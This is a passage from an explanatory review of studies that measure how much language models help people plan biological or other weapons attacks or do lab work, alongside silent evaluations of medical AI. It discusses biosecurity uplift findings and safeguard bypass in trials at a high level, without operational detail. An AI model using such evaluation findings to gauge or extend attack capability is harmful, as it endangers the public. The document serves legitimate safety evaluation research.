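In the biological version, volunteers write a plan for an attack or answer questions about laboratory work, with or without a model. Early studies found that the model helped little. RAND's 2024 exercise divided 15 teams between internet access alone and internet access with a language model, then had experts grade the plans. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the biologists' answers were 0.88 points more accurate with GPT-4 and the students' 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

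Neither study was large enough to detect a moderate effect reliably. Even if RAND had split its 15 teams as evenly as possible, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. With 25 biologists in each arm, OpenAI had the same chance of detecting a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations. RAND's volunteers also used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them, while OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less.

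Vaccaro and colleagues say that when a study finds no significant result, researchers should use equivalence testing before anyone calls the model safe. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large a gain would be harmless, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. A p-value of 0.64 does not rule out a larger gain, and with only 15 teams the data are also compatible with a worrying one.

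Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies of this kind had sometimes involved only eight to ten people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with more highly trained participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference, though again no plan was fully workable.

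### Novices on hard biology questions

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of laboratory biology eight sets of difficult tasks, all on a computer. The sets included the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, described in the last section, and coding tasks such as controlling simulated laboratory equipment. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the data collection. Participants without AI could use the internet but had to turn off AI summaries in their searches. Participants could spend up to an hour and a half on an ordinary question and up to 13 hours on the longest task.

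Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the headline result describes them as 4.16 times as accurate. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and a little over 17 percent with them, or about 3.4 times as high. The uplift is large by either measure, but most answers were wrong in both groups.

Novices scored 27.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI models and 5.1 percent without them, while expert virologists scored 22.2 percent. On a set of questions about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 41.3 percent with models and 10.4 percent without them, while experts scored 31.0 percent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90.

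The only task set on which models did not raise scores was a long virology design problem. Participants without models scored 58.2 percent and those with them 53.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it, and they suggest this removed the part of the work where a model helps most. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

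The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten people did all the work on six of the eight task sets. They took turns working with and without models on a fixed schedule, without random assignment. A few participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which may have made them better users than a typical novice. In a group of ten, a couple of skilled users can move the average a good deal.

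The study has drawn little criticism so far. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with an AI model's help, correctly points out that 17 percent is still low in absolute terms, which the phrase "4.16 times" obscures. It also argues that only the long virology problem was sensitive enough to set off a model's safeguards. If so, the finding that 89.6 percent of participants with models reported no difficulty with safeguards is unsurprising and shows little about how well those safeguards work. The post probably goes too far in calling the other tasks benign, since one set dealt with dangerous pathogens. But Zhang and colleagues also go too far in concluding that safeguards hardly hinder misuse.

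Participants were also overconfident. When those with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those without models. Even with a model, a person following a long procedure would make several mistakes while certain of being right, and would have no way to spot them.

### Two tests of attack plans from 2026

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger planning study with an unreleased model and 527 non-experts. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each participant received a fictional attacker's profile and budget and wrote a plan on paper.

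One of three groups of participants planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it the next. The second group planned without the model, and the third used it from the start. This let the researchers measure generative uplift, the gain when a model helps write a plan from scratch, separately from revisionist uplift, the gain when it helps improve an existing plan. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing which plans involved the model.

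The researchers counted an uplift as material only if a measure of quality improved by at least a tenth of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four kinds, although experts rated the instruction in 19 percent of the model-assisted ones as equal to an expert's or better. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model and repeated the test, and the new version stayed below the threshold.

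Two features of the design could bias the result in opposite directions. Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, so part of any improvement could come from the extra time, which would exaggerate the uplift. The decision rule could hide a real effect because it requires the effect to appear in both comparisons. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues advise lenient corrections in safety studies for this reason. The biological result is the best evidence so far that one model gave such planners little help, but it depends on a strict rule, so "no material uplift" does not mean "no uplift".

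Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial of Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trial had no group that used only the internet.

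Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. The trial had no control arm, so it did not measure uplift and cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It addressed a narrower question that also matters to a developer, which is whether Beam adds anything to what people can already download.

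The single high score deserves more attention than the averages because a company worried about attackers wants to know how many novices a model could turn into capable planners. Here it was one in ten, but with so few people, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. The score of 56 also depends on the judgement of the one expert who graded the plans.

### Why help showed up in some tasks and not others

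| Study | People and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public, everyday medical cases | Under 34.5% with AI, about 47% without |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 medical students, written cases of joint and immune disease | 77.5% with AI, 32.4% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, hard biology questions | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
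| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates, written plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with some biology, attack plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection AI | Novices, a laboratory plan | Median of zero with either model |

The second row is evidence against reading the first and third rows as a difference between medicine and biology. In this randomized trial, students with a language model were far more likely to put the correct diagnosis first (adjusted odds ratio 7.0). In one case, about a rare inflammatory disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

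The strength of the control arm explains much of the pattern. In both domains, users scored well below what the models scored alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone scored 60.5 percent on LAB-Bench and novices using them scored 42.2 percent. On a set of molecular biology questions, the figures were 49.2 and 25.3 percent. Novices who reach half the model's score still do well if people without the model score 5 percent. Bean and colleagues' participants reached only about a third, and the control group could find good answers on a health service website.

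The kind of question probably matters as well. A biology question contains everything the model needs, so a novice can pass it on unchanged. Participants in the medical trial had to decide which parts of a story were relevant, as patients do, and then choose among the model's suggestions. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible diagnosis, which may be why they gained so much. But expertise doesn't guarantee a large gain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

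Time and pay differed too. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, while Zhang and colleagues paid $28 to $50 an hour and allowed hours per task. The biology study also used models that were about a year newer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed to the difference in results. A useful experiment would give members of the public the British scenarios again with a current model and let half of them paste in the full text. If that half did much better, the main problem would be how people describe their symptoms.

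The planning studies are harder to reconcile. Anthropic found gains where Gupta and colleagues found none in biology, but the two used different models, people and grading rules. Short questions have an answer key, so a correct answer always scores, but a plan can lose most of its marks for one fatal mistake even if the model greatly improved the rest. Grading plans by expert opinion also adds noise, which makes a real gain harder to detect.

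### What a written answer can't show

The experts in Gupta and colleagues' study had to estimate each plan's chance of success, and nobody can check those estimates. A medical scenario is easier to score because doctors can agree on the right service, but participants do not have to live with their choice. A real patient may ignore advice to call an ambulance, or call one without being advised to because the pain gets worse.

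Hiding from graders which group wrote each answer may not work well either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models wrote answers that were on average about 38 words longer and had more step-by-step lists. Experts who grade plans could learn to recognise this style or mistake length and tidy structure for quality, and either would make the model look more helpful than it was.

Volunteers differ from the people they stand in for. A paid participant has little reason to keep trying after a frustrating hour, whereas a determined attacker could learn which model to trust and return to a failed step. The biology studies therefore probably understate what a persistent person could get from a model. In medicine the effect could go either way, because someone who is really ill cares more about the answer and knows how the pain feels, but may be too frightened or confused to describe it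 well.

A written plan doesn't show whether its writer could do the work by hand. Researchers can safely test part of this ability by having novices carry out harmless laboratory procedures.

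## Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes

A novice may copy out a good answer about growing cells and then kill the cells by handling them badly. To test skill as well as knowledge, researchers give novices harmless laboratory work that resembles part of a dangerous project. Some novices have an AI system and others don't, and the researchers count how many in each group finish the work.

The hard part of these trials is choosing the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* lists five properties of a good one. It must be safe even when a beginner makes a likely mistake. It should be hard enough that few people finish without AI, because a task that everyone can finish leaves no room for uplift. It should resemble what a particular kind of attacker, with particular resources, would have to do. Participants should be able to try later parts after failing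 an earlier one. Success should be measured with an instrument rather than judged by an observer.

These requirements conflict because the safest tasks tend to resemble the dangerous work least. Researchers also learn little from a task so hard that almost nobody in either group finishes it.

### A pilot with ten people

The same paper, from December 2025, reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

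The results of the second attempt are less clear. The paper reports final totals of four out of five with o1 and three out of five without it, but it describes only two control participants finishing, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the final totals partly reflect that help.

The observations were more useful than the totals. In an earlier version, volunteers could speak to ChatGPT and show it things on video, but most found this distracting and went back to text. ChatGPT also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. This error seemed to go away with o1, although some people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

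The pilot's researchers concluded that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power and instead record in detail what happens at each step. Giving up on statistical power goes too far, since without a formal test it is easy to read too much into three successes against one. Keeping detailed records is sound advice, as records of individual steps later changed how researchers understood a much larger trial.

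### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial about 15 times as large. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

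Participants attempted five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed a core series that resembles the way scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

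Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the internet plus language models and 76 to the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post questions. In the exit survey, only four people in the control group reported using AI to help with the study.

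The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, and staff mixed the groups' samples together before judging them. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. After the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group, they lowered the standard for the virus task because the supplied materials were not enough to meet the original one. The blinding also matters because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, paid part of the cost and had a seat on the advisory board, though it had no authority over the design.

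An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers watched the sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials that were unrelated to one another, so a participant who finished every task would not have made anything dangerous.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

| Task | With models | Internet only |
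|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059), where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The test was one-sided, meaning that it could detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give a p-value roughly twice as large. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). This analysis leaves out people after random assignment, which can undo the balance between the groups and may make the lower p-value misleading.

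With models of the same generation, Zhang and colleagues' novices had gained far more on tasks done at a computer.

### What nine completions can show

Nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people with models and two fewer without them had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8 percent with models and 3.9 percent without, and the press would have reported that AI doubles a novice's chances.

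Pilot runs had led the researchers to expect completion rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. With about 75 people in each group, a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap that wide. But 6.6 percent of the control group finished, about a third of the expected rate. With so few finishing, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (to about 12 percent completion) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17 percent). By the usual formula, researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

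The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The trial gives good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but very little against a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the many successes in growing cells help estimate the effect on producing a virus, which few participants managed. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, if the model's assumptions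 hold) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5 percent.

This is weaker evidence than the planned test. The researchers turned to pooling after they had seen how few people finished, which left more room to choose, even unintentionally, a method that favoured one answer. They did pick the model by a standard procedure, and the alternatives they tried gave similar pooled estimates. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks are related. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because it also uses results from the individual tasks. A gain on a typical task also does not establish a gain on the whole sequence, which an attacker would need to complete.

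The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was larger in the model group. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) This result is less impressive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a lead at the first step carries over to the later ones. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

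The models most likely helped people get started. People with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. A quicker start could still matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

### What the experts had forecast

Before the results came out, 77 people predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core sequence. The median answers were:

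| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

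The virologists' forecasts of uplift were better than the table suggests. They greatly overestimated what novices could do, but they expected models to raise the completion rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Part of the surprise was therefore about novices' abilities rather than AI.

### Wrong advice

DNA assembly had the oddest result. The model group was ahead at every step except the last, where slightly fewer of them succeeded. According to the trial's original records, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. This looked like strong evidence that poor hands-on skill was the problem, since 44 people seemed to have had what they needed and failed anyway.

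Researchers at SecureBio and RAND checked this by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain that many of the 56 requested several items, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose choices could have worked.

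The 77 people in the model group therefore divide as follows:

- 17 never requested materials.
- 31 made a choice that could not have worked.
- 17 made a workable choice and failed anyway.
- 12 succeeded.

Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 12 succeeded (41 percent). If all 56 people had been in a position to succeed, the same 12 successes would have given a rate of 21 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper limit, because the people who chose badly might also have failed at the lab work.

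Choosing the materials can be done entirely at a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful there. The models often gave wrong advice, and novices couldn't tell. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the conversations, so the two teams mostly agree about what happened but differ on how much of the failure it explains. The new counts cover only the model group, so by themselves they can't show whether people did worse with a model's wrong advice than they would have with a search engine.

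Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If they are right, the largest cause of failure in this task may be gone. The success rate still might not rise to 41 percent, because some of the people who made bad choices might also have been careless in the laboratory. Better advice about materials would not help the 17 people who never asked for any, unless it also got them started.

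### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many writers on biological weapons think the need for tacit knowledge protects the public, because a chatbot can't pass on skill that people gain only by doing. How much it protects them is disputed.

More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence despite having a fully equipped laboratory, free materials, unlimited attempts and 156 hours, which supports the case for the barrier. In the DNA task, 17 of the 29 participants who chose workable materials still failed. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn hands-on skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they look healthy, better by watching than by reading. If so, a user could still spoil the experiment even if the model answered every question perfectly. A real project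 would also have more steps at which to fail.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, respond that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has described takes years, and they agree that this judgement is a barrier. But they argue that the simplest way to cause harm needs only the basic skills, which many people already have. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems.

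Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, even if experts describe it as a craft. They are weaker evidence about a novice working alone, because students have teachers, and it is disputed whether a chatbot can replace a teacher. The control group offers more direct evidence. In eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI, more than half of the group learned to keep human cells growing. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be harder, because people usually learn it from a mentor.

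The trial partly supports both sides, and their disagreement seems to depend on two questions. The first is whether participants had enough time. If the missing skills take weeks to months to learn, a trial of half-days over eight weeks ends just as participants are becoming competent, and a longer trial should show completion rising in both groups. If completion stayed at 6 percent after six months, the barrier would look much harder to overcome. The second is whether the simplest way to cause harm needs only basic skills. Researchers can't settle this in public, because a convincing argument would have to describe the method.

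Automation could make part of the dispute irrelevant by removing the need for manual skill. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 variations of a common method for making proteins. But someone who wanted to misuse such a laboratory would have to get the work past the company that owns it, and this project did not test that obstacle because Ginkgo was a partner.

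### Does the harmless task stand for the dangerous one?

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes the evidence as a set of snapshots. An attacker would have to get materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and nobody can test that whole chain. The Active Site trial covers part of the laboratory work.

The trial was easier for its participants than a real project would be for an attacker. They didn't have to buy equipment or find premises, and they did the tasks separately, so they never had to start one task with the product of another. The researchers had simplified some of the work, especially the DNA task. The virus they used is also simpler to make than many others, according to Active Site. If 6 percent of novices finish under these conditions, fewer would presumably finish a real project in the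 same time.

Other features made the task harder. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. They had a fixed number of hours and, as paid volunteers, less reason to persist than a determined attacker. Many also used the models poorly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment is often the best way to ask what went wrong. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more use alone was not enough.

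These objections tend to mix up how likely a novice is to succeed at all with how much AI adds. Free equipment raises the success rate of both groups and may leave the difference between them unchanged. The ban on asking people for help probably makes AI look more useful than it would be in practice, because a control participant who could write to a friendly biologist would have less need of a chatbot. Supplying the materials makes AI look less useful, because it removes a stage at which a model might have given useful advice.

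Researchers must also decide whom to test. A biology graduate who is stuck on one problem could probably gain more from a model than a novice who doesn't know what to ask, and would need less help to become dangerous. But there are far more novices than graduates, so a small gain among novices could matter more in total. Nobody appears to have published a trial of AI uplift among trained biologists doing laboratory work.

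Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for the AI evaluation group METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. He notes that many people are slow to learn how to use a model well, and that others can take months to build tools that make it more useful. Both suggest that the trials underestimate the effect. He also points out that the trial directly addressed only the danger of a novice using AI to do laboratory work he couldn't otherwise do.

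Nobody can measure a trial-level association for attacks, and the nearest substitute is expert guesses. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It roughly doubled, to 0.7 percent, when the forecasters imagined a future laboratory trial in which the completion rate was five times as high with models as without (25 percent against 5 percent).

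Most forecasters also thought that success in these tasks would correlate strongly with success in a full virus-building project lasting several months. So they treated the harmless tasks as a good proxy for laboratory ability and a much weaker one for an outbreak, which seems right. But their estimates are very uncertain, and the middle half of the first forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. When 65 forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

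### Newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Most tests of newer models that bear on laboratory work evaluate the model alone, like OpenAI's tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. The reanalysis of the DNA task comes closer because it deals with mistakes that misled real novices, but it too compares advice, not what people do with it.

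After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of a model group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. They did not have the reanalysis, and if wrong advice caused as much of the failure as the reanalysis suggests, 7 percent may be too low. A repeat of the same size could reliably detect only a rise to 20 percent or more. Distinguishing 7 percent from the control group's 6.6 percent would require tens of thousands of people.

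A better repeat would recruit more people or give them more time, and would let them attempt the virus task even if they hadn't succeeded at growing cells, as the Los Alamos pilot's researchers recommend. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts too, but warns that these will be harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and studying what specialists can do with AI requires closer supervision than studying beginners who grow harmless cells.

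## Studies with real patients in which the AI cannot affect care

Evaluators of medical AI can study real cases as well as run laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, because people fall ill regardless of the research. Researchers can give an AI system the facts of a real case and keep its answer from whoever treats the patient, so a wrong answer harms nobody.

Researchers can test the AI on past records, or run it on current patients without showing its output to the clinicians treating them. They can also let it advise one clinician, whose plan is not carried out, while a second clinician examines and treats the patient.

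### Past records

Testing a model on past records is the cheapest of these methods. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the early version of a paper that *Science* published in April 2026, describes a test on patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. Researchers gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 and two doctors the records of 76 patients at three stages of care, from triage to admission, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the information that physicians had at each stage and outperformed both doctors overall.

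This is a harder test than an exam, but the two doctors also worked from the records, so the study did not compare the model with the doctor who saw the patient and decided what went into the chart.

Stored records can also mislead researchers about timing. On a ward, a blood result may arrive after the decision it should have informed, or the software may fail to fetch it. Researchers using the records have to reconstruct what staff knew and when, and they can get this wrong.

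### Silent evaluation

A silent evaluation avoids that problem by running the system on new cases as they come in. The developers freeze the system beforehand, it makes its predictions inside the hospital's own computer network, and clinicians never see them. The method is also called a "shadow trial" or "silent trial", among other names (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). Such trials are still uncommon. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running them, cites a review that found 75 across 16 countries.

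A recent example comes from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Some lung cancers carry a mutation in the EGFR gene, and doctors need to know this before choosing the first drug. Full gene sequencing takes two to three weeks. A rapid test takes about two days, but it uses up tissue from a tiny biopsy, sometimes leaving too little for sequencing. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, built a system called EAGLE that predicts the mutation from an image of the ordinary biopsy slide.

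The researchers proposed skipping the rapid test when EAGLE's score was very low or very high and running it for all scores in between. They chose three pairs of cut-off scores using 374 earlier samples, then kept them fixed while EAGLE ran on 197 new samples from May to August 2024. The table gives the results for the strictest and loosest pairs, judged against full sequencing.

| | Strict cut-offs | Loose cut-offs |
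|---|---|---|
| Rapid tests avoided, earlier samples | 25% | 43% |
| Rapid tests avoided, silent evaluation | 18% | 43% |
| Negative results that were correct | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Positive results that were correct | 100% | 98.4% |

In earlier years, 95.4 percent of the rapid test's negative results and 98.8 percent of its positive results had been correct when it was used alone, so the combined procedure did about as well with fewer tests. With the strict cut-offs, the combined procedure saved fewer tests than the earlier samples had suggested, which is the kind of shortfall a silent evaluation is meant to detect. EAGLE's result was ready in a median of 44 minutes.

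Another group later tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients from a different cancer centre, in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random tumour with the mutation than to a random tumour without it. The AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.890 in the silent evaluation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the silent evaluation included only samples from the original tumour, while about 40 percent of the new samples came from elsewhere in the body, where EAGLE is less accurate. On a similar mixture at its home hospital, EAGLE had an AUC of 0.847.

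The calculated saving of 18 to 43 percent in rapid tests assumes that doctors in New York followed the rule every time, but nobody actually skipped a test. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* says that running an AI silently can establish its accuracy and technical reliability but cannot directly show that pathologists' workload falls. Campanella and colleagues say that a trial is still needed to measure EAGLE's effect on decisions and patients, but they also describe their results as demonstrating "real-world clinical utility", which overstates them.

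Under the trial-level method, every patient in a silent evaluation counts as a control, because the AI does not affect their care. Researchers can test whether its predictions are associated with individual patients' outcomes, but they cannot estimate the effect of using it.

Lung cancer was also a favourable case, because the mutation is there whatever the doctors do. Many medical predictions, however, concern events that care can change. For example, a system may warn that a patient is about to develop a dangerous infection. If a nurse who hasn't seen the warning notices the same signs and calls a doctor, who prevents the infection, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

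Hiding an AI's predictions from staff prevents the predictions from changing the outcomes they are tested against. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers predicted how long children would stay in hospital for 1,052 admissions over six months, without showing staff the predictions. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned to send the child home on the fifth day and made the prediction come true.

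*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for severe infections, notes that silent trials also complicate equipoise and informed consent, because some patients' doctors may not receive a warning they could have acted on. Withholding warnings seems defensible while nobody knows whether they are any good, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence builds up that they are. Researchers should therefore decide in advance when the silent period ends.

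### The Nigerian clinics

Silent evaluation suits systems that make predictions by themselves. But an AI adviser works through a clinician, so researchers have to let a clinician use it and then keep the resulting plan from reaching the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

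Each of the 660 patients first saw a community health worker. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the only providers in understaffed public clinics. The worker wrote down the patient's symptoms, a diagnosis and a plan, and could revise the plan after a language model commented on the notes. The workers did not give patients a diagnosis or order anything. A physician then assessed each patient independently and provided the treatment.

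This produced two plans for every patient from the same worker, one written before the AI's feedback and one after it. Abaluck and colleagues compared them in four ways:

- The physician who had treated the patient rated both plans without being told which was which.
- The researchers counted how far each plan differed from the physician's own.
- Laboratory tests showed who had malaria, a urinary tract infection or anaemia. Staff offered these tests to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.
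- Academic doctors from local teaching institutions read the notes afterwards for 59 of the patients, also without knowing which plan was which.

Because of a software fault, the clinics' record system always labeled the plan written without AI as plan A until late February, instead of assigning the labels A and B at random. Physicians read plan A first. Abaluck and colleagues dropped the ratings from those weeks, which cut the sample for this comparison from 660 patients to 491 (450 in the main results), and registered the decision when they discovered the fault. Dropping the ratings was right because later data showed that physicians judged whichever plan they read first more harshly, so the early ratings would have favored the AI. However, the remaining patients were less ill. Physicians considered 24 percent of them seriously ill, compared with 33 percent of the full sample.

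| Comparison | Patients | Without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating physician found an error in the plan | 450 | 64% | 0.9 points lower, not significant |
| Plan lacked a drug the physician prescribed | 660 | 66% | 1.4 points lower, borderline |
| Wrong treatment, judged by laboratory tests | Those eligible for testing | 7.4% | 0.4 points lower, not significant |
| Academic doctors found an error in the plan | 59 | 63% | 15.8 points lower, significant |

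The health workers said the AI had helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54 percent. But the treating physicians saw almost no difference. Their ratings rule out a fall in faulty plans of more than about four percentage points, by a rough calculation from the published margin of error. They did find slightly fewer missing drugs and care instructions, but also more tests that were useless. The study found a weak sign that AI reduced the most harmful plans, which are rare and matter most, so a larger study might find a real benefit.

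The results for laboratory testing were mixed. With AI, health workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests, which was mostly sensible in the dry season, when few people have malaria. They ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and these extra tests found one case of each. In one visit the AI advised a test to confirm malaria before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

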